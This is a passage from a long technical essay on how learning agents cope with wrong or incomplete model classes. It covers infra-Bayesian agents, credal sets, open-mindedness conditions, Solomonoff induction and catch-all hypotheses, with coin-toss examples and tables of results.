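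Bob is a Bayesian with a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bets influence neither. Whatever that distribution is, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2 for the question that Omega asks. One of the two bets therefore has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so Bob always bets. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, and in every other case Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His real expected payoff is

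1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475

Ingrid's credal set contains every joint distribution that gives the answers these probabilities, however Omega's choice depends on them. For any plan that includes a bet, some member of the set has Omega choosing the question to make her lose, which makes her expected payoff −$0.475 or worse. Refusing pays $0 under every member, so Ingrid refuses.

Ingrid avoids Bob's loss without modeling how Omega thinks. But her set does contain the true distribution, because it contains every way of choosing the question. If she had assumed that Omega picks a question at random, she would have bet and lost as Bob did.

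### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that chooses by maximin can run into trouble with the generalized Bayes' rule, because conditioning may lead it to abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It considers two environments and has no probabilities for them:

- In Copy, it receives 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise.
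- In Reverse Heads, it receives 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" after tails is best in Copy and costs nothing in Reverse Heads, so only the response to heads is in question. These are the expected rewards before the toss:

| Response to heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
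| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent plans to say "tails". Then the coin lands heads, and the agent conditions both environments on that. Each response is now worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both responses have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has reason to keep to its plan.

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by tracking each environment's value on the branch that did not happen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the method for finitely many outcomes. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is an offset. Its value for a payoff f is λ · E_μ[f] + b. An infradistribution here is a set of affine measures, and the agent values f at the lowest value any of them gives. A credal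 set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

When the agent observes an event L, each affine measure changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here μL is μ restricted to L, and g is the payoff of the agent's plan on the branches that L rules out. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1.

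In the example, Copy and Reverse Heads each keep a scale of 1/2, and they gain offsets of 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. Before rescaling, which doesn't affect the ranking, "heads" is worth min(0.5 + 0.5, 0 + 0.25) = 0.25 and "tails" is worth min(0 + 0.5, 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.5. These are the values the agent started with, so it keeps to its plan. The offsets make its choices consistent over time, but they don't help with a wrong model class, because the agent calculates them from distributions it already had.

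### Learning which hypotheses are true

Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast whenever the forecast lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept straying from a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit steadily and eventually hold more money than the whole market contains, which is impossible. The forecasts must therefore stay close to every true hypothesis.

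How close the forecasts come to a true hypothesis depends on the number of hypotheses, n. Appel and Kosoy measure the gap between a forecast and a credal set by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared distances from a true hypothesis add up to at most ln(2n/δ) over all the rounds. For two hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 4.4, even over a million tosses. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the forecasts predict more reward than the agent receives, which keeps them from overestimating reward for long. The agent then chooses actions that either have high predicted reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart.

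For several kinds of problem, this line of work has produced regret that grows no faster than about √T, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, the total regret is then about 10 times as large and the average regret per round about a tenth of what it was. The framework began with Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. (A bandit is a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines.)

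| Work | Problem | Regret bound | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear robust bandits | √T, times the square of the class's dimension | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear robust bandits | √T, times the class's dimension | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Robust decision processes with states, in episodes | √T, where the best earlier bound was T^(2/3) | Not shown |
| Kosoy and Pathak | A special case of linear robust bandits | √T | Yes |

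In the problem with states, Appel and Kosoy need only hypotheses that constrain what follows one recommended action in each state at each step and place no constraints on what follows any other action.

Computing time matters because the theory is for agents that are too small to describe their environment. In Kosoy and Pathak's special case, the options and the outcomes are points in two balls, and a hypothesis restricts only the average outcome, through linear equations. A simple version of their learner repeats one option for a block of rounds, averages the outcomes and checks whether the average fits its current guess about which averages are possible. If it doesn't, the learner enlarges the guess to include it. Each enlargement increases the guess's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only a few. Over T rounds, the simple version has a regret of about T^(2/3). A more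 refined version achieves √T, which no learner can improve on by more than logarithmic factors.

Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. So partial hypotheses are not necessarily easy to learn with, even though each describes less of the world than a complete model would.

### The assumption that remains

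All of these bounds apply only to environments consistent with some hypothesis in the class. Appel and Kosoy say that the realizability assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic", not that it disappears. Kosoy and Pathak state that the class "contains a ground truth hypothesis". If the coin agent's only hypothesis is "0.4 to 0.6" and the coin lands heads 80% of the time, its class contains no true hypothesis and the theorems give no bound on its losses.

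Other learning theories that use credal sets make a similar assumption. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses several training sets to infer a credal set, which represents how the distribution of the data may vary. It proves some of its error bounds without assuming realizability, but realizability there means that one of the available prediction rules makes no errors, so the credal set can still be wrong. A related paper, *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024), explicitly assumes that the training and test distributions come from the same credal set. A learner that inferred from earlier coins that the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 would have no guarantee for a new coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

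One commenter argued that if some possibilities lie outside the agent's class, the worst case within the class isn't the real worst case, so infra-Bayesianism simplifies the problem of non-realizability but doesn't eliminate it. The reply was that the theory assumes the worst only about what the agent cannot learn, and relies on the universe having some simple properties that are easy to compute and useful to know. Kosoy argued similarly in another discussion that the full truth is outside the class, but that the class probably contains a non-trivial hypothesis that describes the truth more coarsely.

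Using hypotheses that describe only part of the world partly answers the objection that an agent's model class may be wrong. It is much more plausible that the agent's list includes one true constraint than a complete and exact description of the world. But that the list includes a true constraint is still a judgement about the world, and the agent's credal sets don't express the chance that this judgement is wrong.

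Pathak suggested a different use of credal sets, in which the agent keeps complete environments as its hypotheses and uses a credal set to represent its uncertainty about which of them is real. A good policy would then have low expected regret under every distribution in that set. Kosoy objected that this doesn't address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. Such a set covers only the environments among the agent's hypotheses, whereas a single partial hypothesis can cover infinitely many that the agent could never write down.

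### Adding a hypothesis that is always true

The agent can make sure that its class contains a true hypothesis by adding the vacuous hypothesis V, which assigns the vacuous set to every action:

V(a) = Δ(O) for every action a

Every environment that produces observations from O is consistent with V. Adding it costs little in learning speed: with three hypotheses instead of two, the limit on the forecasting error in the market rises from about 4.4 to 4.8. But V guarantees only the best worst-case reward:

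max over a of min over o of r(a, o)

In the coin game this floor is 0, which the agent gets by refusing to trade. Suppose the agent has low regret on both of its hypotheses, "0.4 to 0.6" and V. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, only V is true, and the agent's average loss must shrink to zero, so it can't keep losing 0.15 per toss as the agent in the previous section did.

David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, proves that such a learner exists for any class of hypotheses in which the credal set depends only on the current action. The proof uses a simple policy that usually takes the action with the best average result so far and tries the others more and more rarely. On this coin, an agent following this policy would soon learn that buying pays 0.15 per toss. But V doesn't guarantee that profit, and an agent that always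 refused would satisfy the same bound.

The floor is only as high as the safest action's worst-case value. If the agent had to buy or sell, the floor would be −0.35. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a self-driving car. If nature were completely unconstrained, any action the car took could lead to a crash, so V would guarantee nothing better than the value of a crash. V also covers only the observations in O, so it doesn't allow for a coin that lands on its edge.

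The agent could also give the hypotheses probabilities. In a discussion below Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction, a reader asked about a gambler who might be killed by a meteor at any moment. Suppose the gambler gives 95% to the ordinary game and 5% to "anything could happen". The reply was that the second hypothesis usually does not affect the decision, because its worst case is death whatever the gambler does. The reader objected that some actions, such as saying goodbye to loved ones, would still have value. The answer was that a 5% hypothesis affects the choice only if acting on it means giving up little in the ordinary game, as with calling one's parents.

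Over many rounds, a small weight on V can make a large difference. Suppose the coin agent gives 95% to "0.4 to 0.6" and 5% to V, and chooses a policy for 20,000 tosses in advance. For simplicity, suppose it can only sell or refuse. Selling every time has a worst expected profit of 1,000 under "0.4 to 0.6" and −7,000 under V, so its value is

0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 7,000 = 600

A policy of selling until the losses reach 20, then stopping for good, is worth about 949. Under "0.4 to 0.6", the probability that the losses reach 20 is less than 1 in 5,000, so the agent gives up almost nothing. Under V, it loses little more than 20. After 16 heads in 20 tosses, this agent is down by 3 and still selling. If the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, the agent will stop after about 130 tosses.

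The 5% weight therefore limits the agent's losses and changes what it does when its main hypothesis fails. That partly answers the claim in the regress objection that suspicion makes no difference to an agent's choices. But the agent only stops selling and never learns to buy, because it has no better hypothesis to turn to.

### How detailed the hypotheses must be

Once V is in the class, at least one hypothesis is true, and the question is whether a true one is tight enough to be useful. Matolcsi examined this with environments whose observations the agent cannot influence. In each round the agent can make a foolish choice that only makes it worse off, and some observations are harmful in themselves. However large the class is, some sequences of observations will not match any hypothesis exactly. A policy might make the foolish choice whenever one of those sequences occurs and still have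 low regret on the class.

Loose hypotheses can rule out some of this foolishness. In one of Matolcsi's examples, the harmful observations come in exactly the rounds whose numbers are square-free, meaning not divisible by any square larger than 1. About 61% of numbers are square-free. Suppose the agent has no hypothesis about square-free numbers, but has one under which every fourth and every ninth observation is harmless and anything can happen in the other rounds. Under this hypothesis, nature could do harm in two thirds of the rounds. If the agent acted foolishly whenever it saw the square-free pattern, nature could produce that pattern, giving up harmful observations in only about 6% of rounds and gaining a foolish choice in every round. That policy would have high regret on this hypothesis, so an agent with low regret must behave sensibly on the square-free sequence too, even though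 it cannot describe the sequence exactly.

Unexplained good luck is a bigger problem. Regret compares the agent's rewards with a worst-case value, so an agent doing better than that value can throw away the difference without incurring regret. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and its hypotheses can explain neither event, it could celebrate by touching the stove and still have low regret.

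One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world can be on average. Matolcsi doubts that this works. If the average is over a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations, such as the coin whose runs keep doubling in length, violates every such hypothesis. If the average is over the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to depend on the rate at which the agent discounts the future. The definition of learnability doesn't allow that, because it holds the hypotheses fixed while the rate changes.

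Matolcsi concludes that an infra-Bayesian agent probably still needs a very broad class of very detailed hypotheses, but that this is an improvement on needing a complete model of the environment. The square-free example supports the claim of improvement. It is unknown how broad the class would have to be for a realistic environment.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for small problems with finitely many outcomes. When they gave it a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They then tested it on two options whose chances of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second option, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the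 first had kept giving more rewards, just as the coin agent's limits don't move after 16 heads in 20 tosses. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

The trap-bandit experiment allows for learning. One option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, the better option also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns none and prepares for the worse of the two kinds of world, but it uses the same prior as the Bayesians over which option is better.

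The table gives results for agents that always take the option they currently value most. Regret here is the expected shortfall relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
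| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent takes the trapped option. That option then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, compared with 0.3 for the other, so choosing it once lowers expected reward by 9.6. The infra-Bayesian agent and the Bayesian with the accurate prior typically chose it once, while the Bayesian with the inaccurate prior typically chose it more than 60 times.

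In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduced its reward. The better option yields 0.4 more per round in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to taking the worse option in 99 rounds out of 100. The agent did not switch even after a hundred rounds without a catastrophe.

Aryal and colleagues present their results as a step towards agents that remain robust when their models are misspecified. But both kinds of agent had hypotheses for safe and risky worlds and for both arrangements of the two options, so the true world was always in their class. This was true even of the Bayesian agent with a median regret of 609.6, which had a badly wrong prior. Testing a wrong class would require a danger that neither agent had a hypothesis for, such as a trap under the worse option. The infra-Bayesian agent would be especially exposed to that trap because it treats the worse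 option as safe.

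## Open-mindedness conditions: ruling nothing out in advance

The coin agent gives probability zero to the frequency of heads settling above 0.6, and nothing it observes can change that. A natural response is to forbid such zeros, so that every alternative starts with positive probability and evidence can raise it. Several conditions of this kind exist, and they differ in what counts as an alternative.

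### Regularity, full support and a grain of truth

Regularity, or Cromwell's rule, is the strictest condition. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes it as reserving probabilities 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. An agent can obey it for 20 coin tosses, but not for an endless series. At most ten endless sequences can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a positive probability. Since there are uncountably many sequences, some must get probability 0 even though they are logically possible.

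Full support is easier to satisfy. For coin tosses, it means every finite run of outcomes has positive probability, so Bayes' rule never requires dividing by zero. But an agent with full support may still learn nothing. If it is certain the coin is fair, it gives every run of n tosses a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and its probability for heads on the next toss stays at 1/2 whatever it observes. Every member of the coin set has full support too.

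For learning, the agent needs a grain of truth. Its distribution P contains a grain of H if

P = a · H + (1 − a) · Q

for some weight a > 0 and some distribution Q. If H is true, the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then applies. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, give its exact form: with probability one, the largest difference between P and H over all future events, given the tosses so far, shrinks to zero.

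A grain of H also gives a guarantee that holds even if H is false. Suppose that on each toss a forecaster loses −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the side that landed. Since P gives every run at least a times the probability that H gives it, the agent's total loss exceeds H's by at most ln(1/a). Sterkenburg (2026) uses this bound in *Solomonoff Induction* to show that a mixture of forecasters does almost as well as the best of them on every sequence.

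Suppose an agent assigns 99% probability to a coin landing heads 60% of the time and 1% to it landing heads 80% of the time. After 16 heads in 20 tosses, the agent gives the 80% hypothesis a probability of about 6%, and after 80 heads in 100, 99%. The agent's total log loss never exceeds that of an agent certain of the 80% hypothesis by more than ln 100, or about 4.6. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, an agent certain of the 60% hypothesis would have lost about 92 more than the one certain of the 80% hypothesis.

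This deals with a missing distribution only if somebody has thought to include it. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, the same agent becomes certain that the figure is 80%. None of the three conditions helps with a missing outcome, such as the coin landing on its edge, because they apply only to events in Ω.

### Weak and strong open-mindedness for sets

A credal set is weakly open-minded about an event A if at least one member gives A a positive probability, so that the upper probability U(A) is greater than 0. It is strongly open-minded if every member gives A at least some fixed δ > 0, so that the lower probability L(A) is at least δ. The fixed δ is needed because the members could otherwise give A probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, which are all positive but make the lower probability zero.

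If even one member p gives A probability zero, the generalized Bayes' rule keeps the lower probability at zero. For any evidence E that the rule can handle, p(E) is positive, and

p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E) ≤ p(A) / p(E) = 0

So p still gives A probability zero after the update, which keeps L(A) at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the rule drops members that give E probability zero, so L(A) can rise above zero if the evidence eliminates every member that gave A probability zero. A finite run of tosses can't eliminate any member of the coin set, because every member has full support.

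The upper probability can rise. To see how far, let A be the event that the frequency of heads settles above 0.6, and let H be the coin that lands heads 80% of the time. We widen the coin set by mixing a share x of H into its members:

p = x · H + (1 − x) · q, where q is any member of the original coin set

Since H gives A probability 1 and q gives it 0, the probability of A under p is exactly x. After evidence E, Bayes' rule for two hypotheses gives, as before,

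p(A | E) = R · x / (R · x + 1 − x), where R = H(E) / q(E)

For a run of 20 tosses with 16 heads, H(E) is 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴. One member of the original set gave a chance of 0.6 to the side that landed on each toss, and another gave it 0.4. R therefore ranges from about 1.23 to 4,096.

| Range of x | Before the tosses | After 16 heads in 20 | After 800 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 (weak) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.998 | 0 to 1.000 |
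| 0.01 to 0.1 (strong) | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.012 to 0.998 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Both agents begin by selling tickets on heads at 0.65, because their upper probability for heads is 0.62. After the 20 tosses, that upper probability is about 0.80, so both stop selling. Weak open-mindedness is therefore enough to stop the losses. But the weakly open-minded agent will never buy at 0.65, because its lower probability for heads stays at 0.4. The strongly open-minded agent starts buying after about 490 tosses, if 80% of them land heads.

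The upper probability can also rise sharply on unremarkable data. Twelve heads in 20 tosses, which is ordinary for a coin inside the original limits, would raise it from 0.1 to 0.64.

Strong open-mindedness does not always lead to learning either. Suppose the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and every member gives that hypothesis, H, a probability of at least 1%. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, each member will almost surely converge to the truth. But whatever sequence appears, some q in the original set gave each toss a chance of 0.6 to land as it did. That q gives a typical long sequence more probability than H does, so after 750 heads in 1,000 tosses the lower probability of H is practically zero. The member containing that q fits the tosses so far only by luck, but at every stage some member fits them this well. This cannot happen in the long run if the set mixes H with only finitely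 many rivals and their mixtures.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No distribution can give every sequence a positive probability. A weaker condition requires positive probability only for the computable sequences, meaning those that some program can print. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that an agent that is itself a program cannot meet even this condition. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's project of a formal logic of induction.

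Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a program calculates a probability for each next toss from the tosses so far, and its probability for the side that lands converges to 1 on every computable sequence. We can construct a sequence by running the program before each toss and choosing a side to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable because the procedure computes it. But the program never gives the side that lands a probability above 1/2, which contradicts the assumption.

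Applied to Laplace's rule, the method can produce the familiar sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The rule gives heads probability 1/2 before the first toss, so we may choose heads. It then gives heads 2/3, so we choose tails, which brings the probability back to 1/2, and we repeat the same two choices.

The argument also applies to credal sets. The lower probabilities of heads and tails add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2, and we can always make that outcome the next one in the sequence. Therefore, if a program can calculate a credal set's lower probabilities, there is a computable sequence on which the lower probability of the next outcome never converges to 1. Only weak open-mindedness avoids the argument. The vacuous set is weakly open-minded about every sequence, because for each one it contains a distribution that puts all its weight on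 that sequence, but no amount of data narrows its predictions about what comes next.

### The universal class

One reply is to give up the requirement that the agent be a program. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that mixes all computable hypotheses. In the form that Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend, a hypothesis ν has the weight

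w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Every computable hypothesis has a positive weight, and simple ones have more. For a computable sequence whose shortest program is 100 bits long, the amounts by which the predictions fall short of 1 add up to at most about 69 over the whole infinite sequence.

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that new theories then pose no problem, because the universal class "already contains any reasonable hypothesis". If an agent has been using only part of the class and then thinks of another hypothesis, it gives that hypothesis the weight it should always have had and updates it on the old evidence. The weights also penalize hypotheses that merely fit the data. A program that lists 20 patternless tosses needs about 20 bits for the list, which lowers its weight by a factor of about 2²⁰. This cancels its advantage over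 the fair coin, which gives those tosses probability 2⁻²⁰ where the program gives them 1.

The class contains the 80% coin, the alternating coin and the doubling runs, so it covers every missing distribution in the coin examples so far. It can also help with missing outcomes if the agent predicts raw data, such as the bits from a camera, because a coin on its edge is then another pattern of bits.

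But by Putnam's argument, no program can make these predictions. Solomonoff's method also includes programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities of heads and tails can add up to less than 1. This makes the class large enough to contain the mixture, and a program can approximate the mixture's probability for any run from below. However, predictions are ratios of such probabilities, and Sterkenburg shows that they are harder to obtain. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right prediction, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and the agent can't tell when an estimate is close. If the agent uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, it becomes a computable predictor again, and it fails on some computable sequence.

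Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal offers much guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it for some choice of programming language and time limit. The advice to approximate it is little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

Researchers also disagree about whether the truth is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter say that every known physical system is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature does not share statisticians' computational limits. An agent with the universal prior cannot weigh this disagreement, because it gives zero weight to hypotheses that no program can compute or approximate from below. It therefore still has no doubt about its own model class.

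### Adding theories as they arrive

Wenmackers and Romeijn let the agent begin with a short list of hypotheses and extend it. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion on the first hypothesis and about 1 in 3,000 on the second. She then considers a third hypothesis, that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make five positives certain.

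A standard Bayesian who began with two hypotheses has no probability to give the third. Open-minded Bayesianism adds a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the formulated hypotheses is true. In the vocal version, the catch-all has a prior τ between 0 and 1, but the agent doesn't give τ a value. If wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis Hᵢ among the formulated ones, then

P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) · wᵢ · Hᵢ(E) / [(1 − τ) · Σ wⱼ · Hⱼ(E) + τ · x(E)]

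where x(E), the probability of the evidence under the catch-all, has no value either. The agent therefore can't calculate the posterior of any hypothesis. But the unknowns cancel when it divides one posterior by another, so it can still compare the formulated hypotheses. When someone formulates a new one, the agent takes a prior for it out of τ and applies the old evidence to it. With equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

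The silent version has no τ. All its probabilities are conditional on the truth being among the formulated hypotheses. To add a new hypothesis, the agent assigns it a posterior directly and scales the other posteriors down in proportion.

In the coin example, suppose an agent starts with equal weights on a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, sees 16 heads in 20 tosses, and then thinks of an 80% coin. Each probability in the table is conditional on the hypotheses the agent has formulated at that point.

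| Stage | Fair coin | 60% coin | 80% coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tosses | 0.500 | 0.500 | not formulated |
| After 16 heads in 20 | 0.117 | 0.883 | not formulated |
| Vocal version, with equal priors | 0.018 | 0.136 | 0.846 |
| Silent version, with a chosen posterior of 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.442 | 0.500 |

In both versions the 60% coin stays about 7.6 times as probable as the fair one. The vocal agent's 0.846 follows from the evidence and the equal priors, but the silent agent could have chosen any figure instead of 0.5. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that the old evidence may then play no role, and they recommend a hybrid in which the agent stays silent until a new theory appears, then becomes vocal to work out its posterior.

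This corrects the omission of a distribution once somebody has found it. The vocal version also represents the possibility that the whole list is wrong, by giving it a positive probability τ. But τ has no specific value, so the agent can't use it to price a bet. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their agent's usable beliefs are all conditional on its current list. They also hold the outcome space fixed and leave the agent to decide when to look for a new theory.

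### When new theories keep coming

An agent that accepts every new theory can move away from the true probabilities even after it has found the right hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide show this for the silent version with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The agent already has the right hypothesis, but people keep proposing new ones on which the next toss is certain to land tails. If the agent gives each of these a posterior of 0.2, its probability for tails rises to at least 0.2 each time, although the true chance is 0.1.

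The hybrid agent has limited prior probability to assign to new theories, but this doesn't stop it from favoring theories made to fit past data. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent already considers that hypothesis. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a theory that gives the exact results probability 1. The fair-coin hypothesis gave them a probability of about one in a million. Even if the new theory's prior is only a thousandth of the fair-coin hypothesis's, the new theory becomes about a thousand times as probable. The next tosses may refute it, but then someone can propose another.

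Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to treat each new theory as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. The theory's posterior on arrival then equals its prior, and only later tosses can raise it. They prove that if the total prior for new theories is limited in this way, the agent's forecasts for the next toss converge to the true chances with probability one, once the true hypothesis has been formulated. The proof works because the agent's successive forecasts, taken together, keep a grain of the truth.

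The remedy gives up what the inspector wanted, because the 80% coin would get no credit for the 16 heads that suggested it. With a prior of 1/3, that hypothesis would enter with probability 1/3 instead of 0.846. This seems a reasonable precaution against theories made to fit the data, but harsh on a simple theory that someone happened to think of late.

### New outcomes and reverse Bayesianism

For a missing outcome, the agent has to extend the outcome space itself. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this. If A and B are events that the agent already knew about, and both had positive probability, then the discovery of new possibilities should leave their odds unchanged:

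P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Part of the motivation comes from consumer theory. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø quote Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint that economists using the traditional theory have to discard everything they know about a consumer's preferences whenever a new product appears.

Suppose the coin agent sees a coin land on its edge for the first time and gives this outcome a 1% chance on future tosses. A member of its set that gave heads 0.6 and tails 0.4 now gives them 0.594 and 0.396. Applying the rule to every member moves the limits for heads from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.396 and 0.594. The rule does not determine the 1%, however. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020) identifies this as a key limitation and adds an assumption to narrow down the new probabilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the original theory, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) show that the theory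 also allows arbitrary reversals of preference between the available actions when new consequences appear.

A more basic problem is that the old odds are sometimes wrong. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, credits the counterexamples to Anna Mahtani. In a case of this kind, you believe that all coins of a certain type have a lion on the tails side. Before one is tossed, you give heads, tails and "the lion lands face up" probability 1/2 each. Then you learn that some of these coins have a picture of Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay equal, but the lion should become less probable than heads. Reverse Bayesianism requires all three to stay equal, so the lion takes up the whole probability of tails and Stonehenge gets zero, which rules out the possibility you just discovered.

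Discovering a new possibility can also provide evidence about the old ones. Someone who considers heads and tails equally likely, and then thinks of two-headed coins for the first time, has a reason to consider heads slightly more likely. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the Bayesian practice of changing beliefs as little as possible extends to such discoveries. In a talk on the paper, Stefánsson said that preserving the odds between old possibilities is "not generally fitting" and defended a more restricted principle. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since generalized the original theory so that a discovery can reduce the probability of some old possibilities to zero.

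Roussos proposes a two-stage approach. The agent first works out how its old possibilities fit into the new space, then extends its probabilities to that space. In the example, it would first have to recognize that "tails" and "lion", which it had treated as the same event, are different. But neither stage can begin before the discovery, and the same is true of Levi's extension of old judgements to a longer list of outcomes.

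## The catch-all hypothesis and its missing likelihood

An agent that gives some probability to the catch-all hypothesis reserves that probability for theories that nobody has thought of yet. Open-minded Bayesianism does not specify how much to reserve. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs both this amount and the probability of the evidence if every formulated hypothesis is false.

### How much probability to hold back

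The worry predates the term "catch-all". In a 1962 exchange with Leonard Savage, reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard pointed out that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list is complete. He thought that "it is just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses".

The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the term "catch-all" in a 1970 essay on scientific inference. Its central principle, as he later restated it in *Vindication*, was that a seriously proposed hypothesis needs a "sufficiently high prior probability to allow it a chance to be accepted". But according to Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990), Shimony also reasoned that because experience shows that science is difficult, we should have fairly low priors for the hypotheses we have proposed and "a fairly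 high prior for the catchall hypothesis".

Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all any number. The two reports are compatible if "fairly high" is a rough judgement and not an input to a calculation. Shimony also confined calculations to one inquiry at a time, writing that "the individual investigation delimits an area in which probabilities are calculated" (quoted in de Canson 2024, *The Nature of Awareness Growth*).

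Kyle Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a historical reason for a high prior on the catch-all. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, which is safe only if the right theory was among the candidates. Stanford takes up a question from the physicist Pierre Duhem, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*). He answers that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine serious alternatives, which, according to Votsis's review of the book, were about as well confirmed by the available evidence as the theories of the day. He infers that there are still "theoretical alternatives remaining unconceived by us" (quoted in *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, 2025). According to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral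 problem*, the likely existence of such alternatives means that elimination can't justify high confidence in our best fundamental theories.

This supports a large catch-all in fundamental physics, but much less in the case of a coin, where people have long experience of what can go wrong. It also suggests that some unconceived theories fit the evidence well, but doesn't show how much of the catch-all's probability belongs to them.

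According to John Earman (1992), when someone proposes a new theory, the agent "shaves off" some of the catch-all's probability and gives it to that theory. The catch-all therefore "serves as a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories", a phrase that Wenmackers and Romeijn quote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a simple medical example, in which a newly discovered disease becomes a separate explanation for symptoms that doctors could previously attribute only to something unknown.

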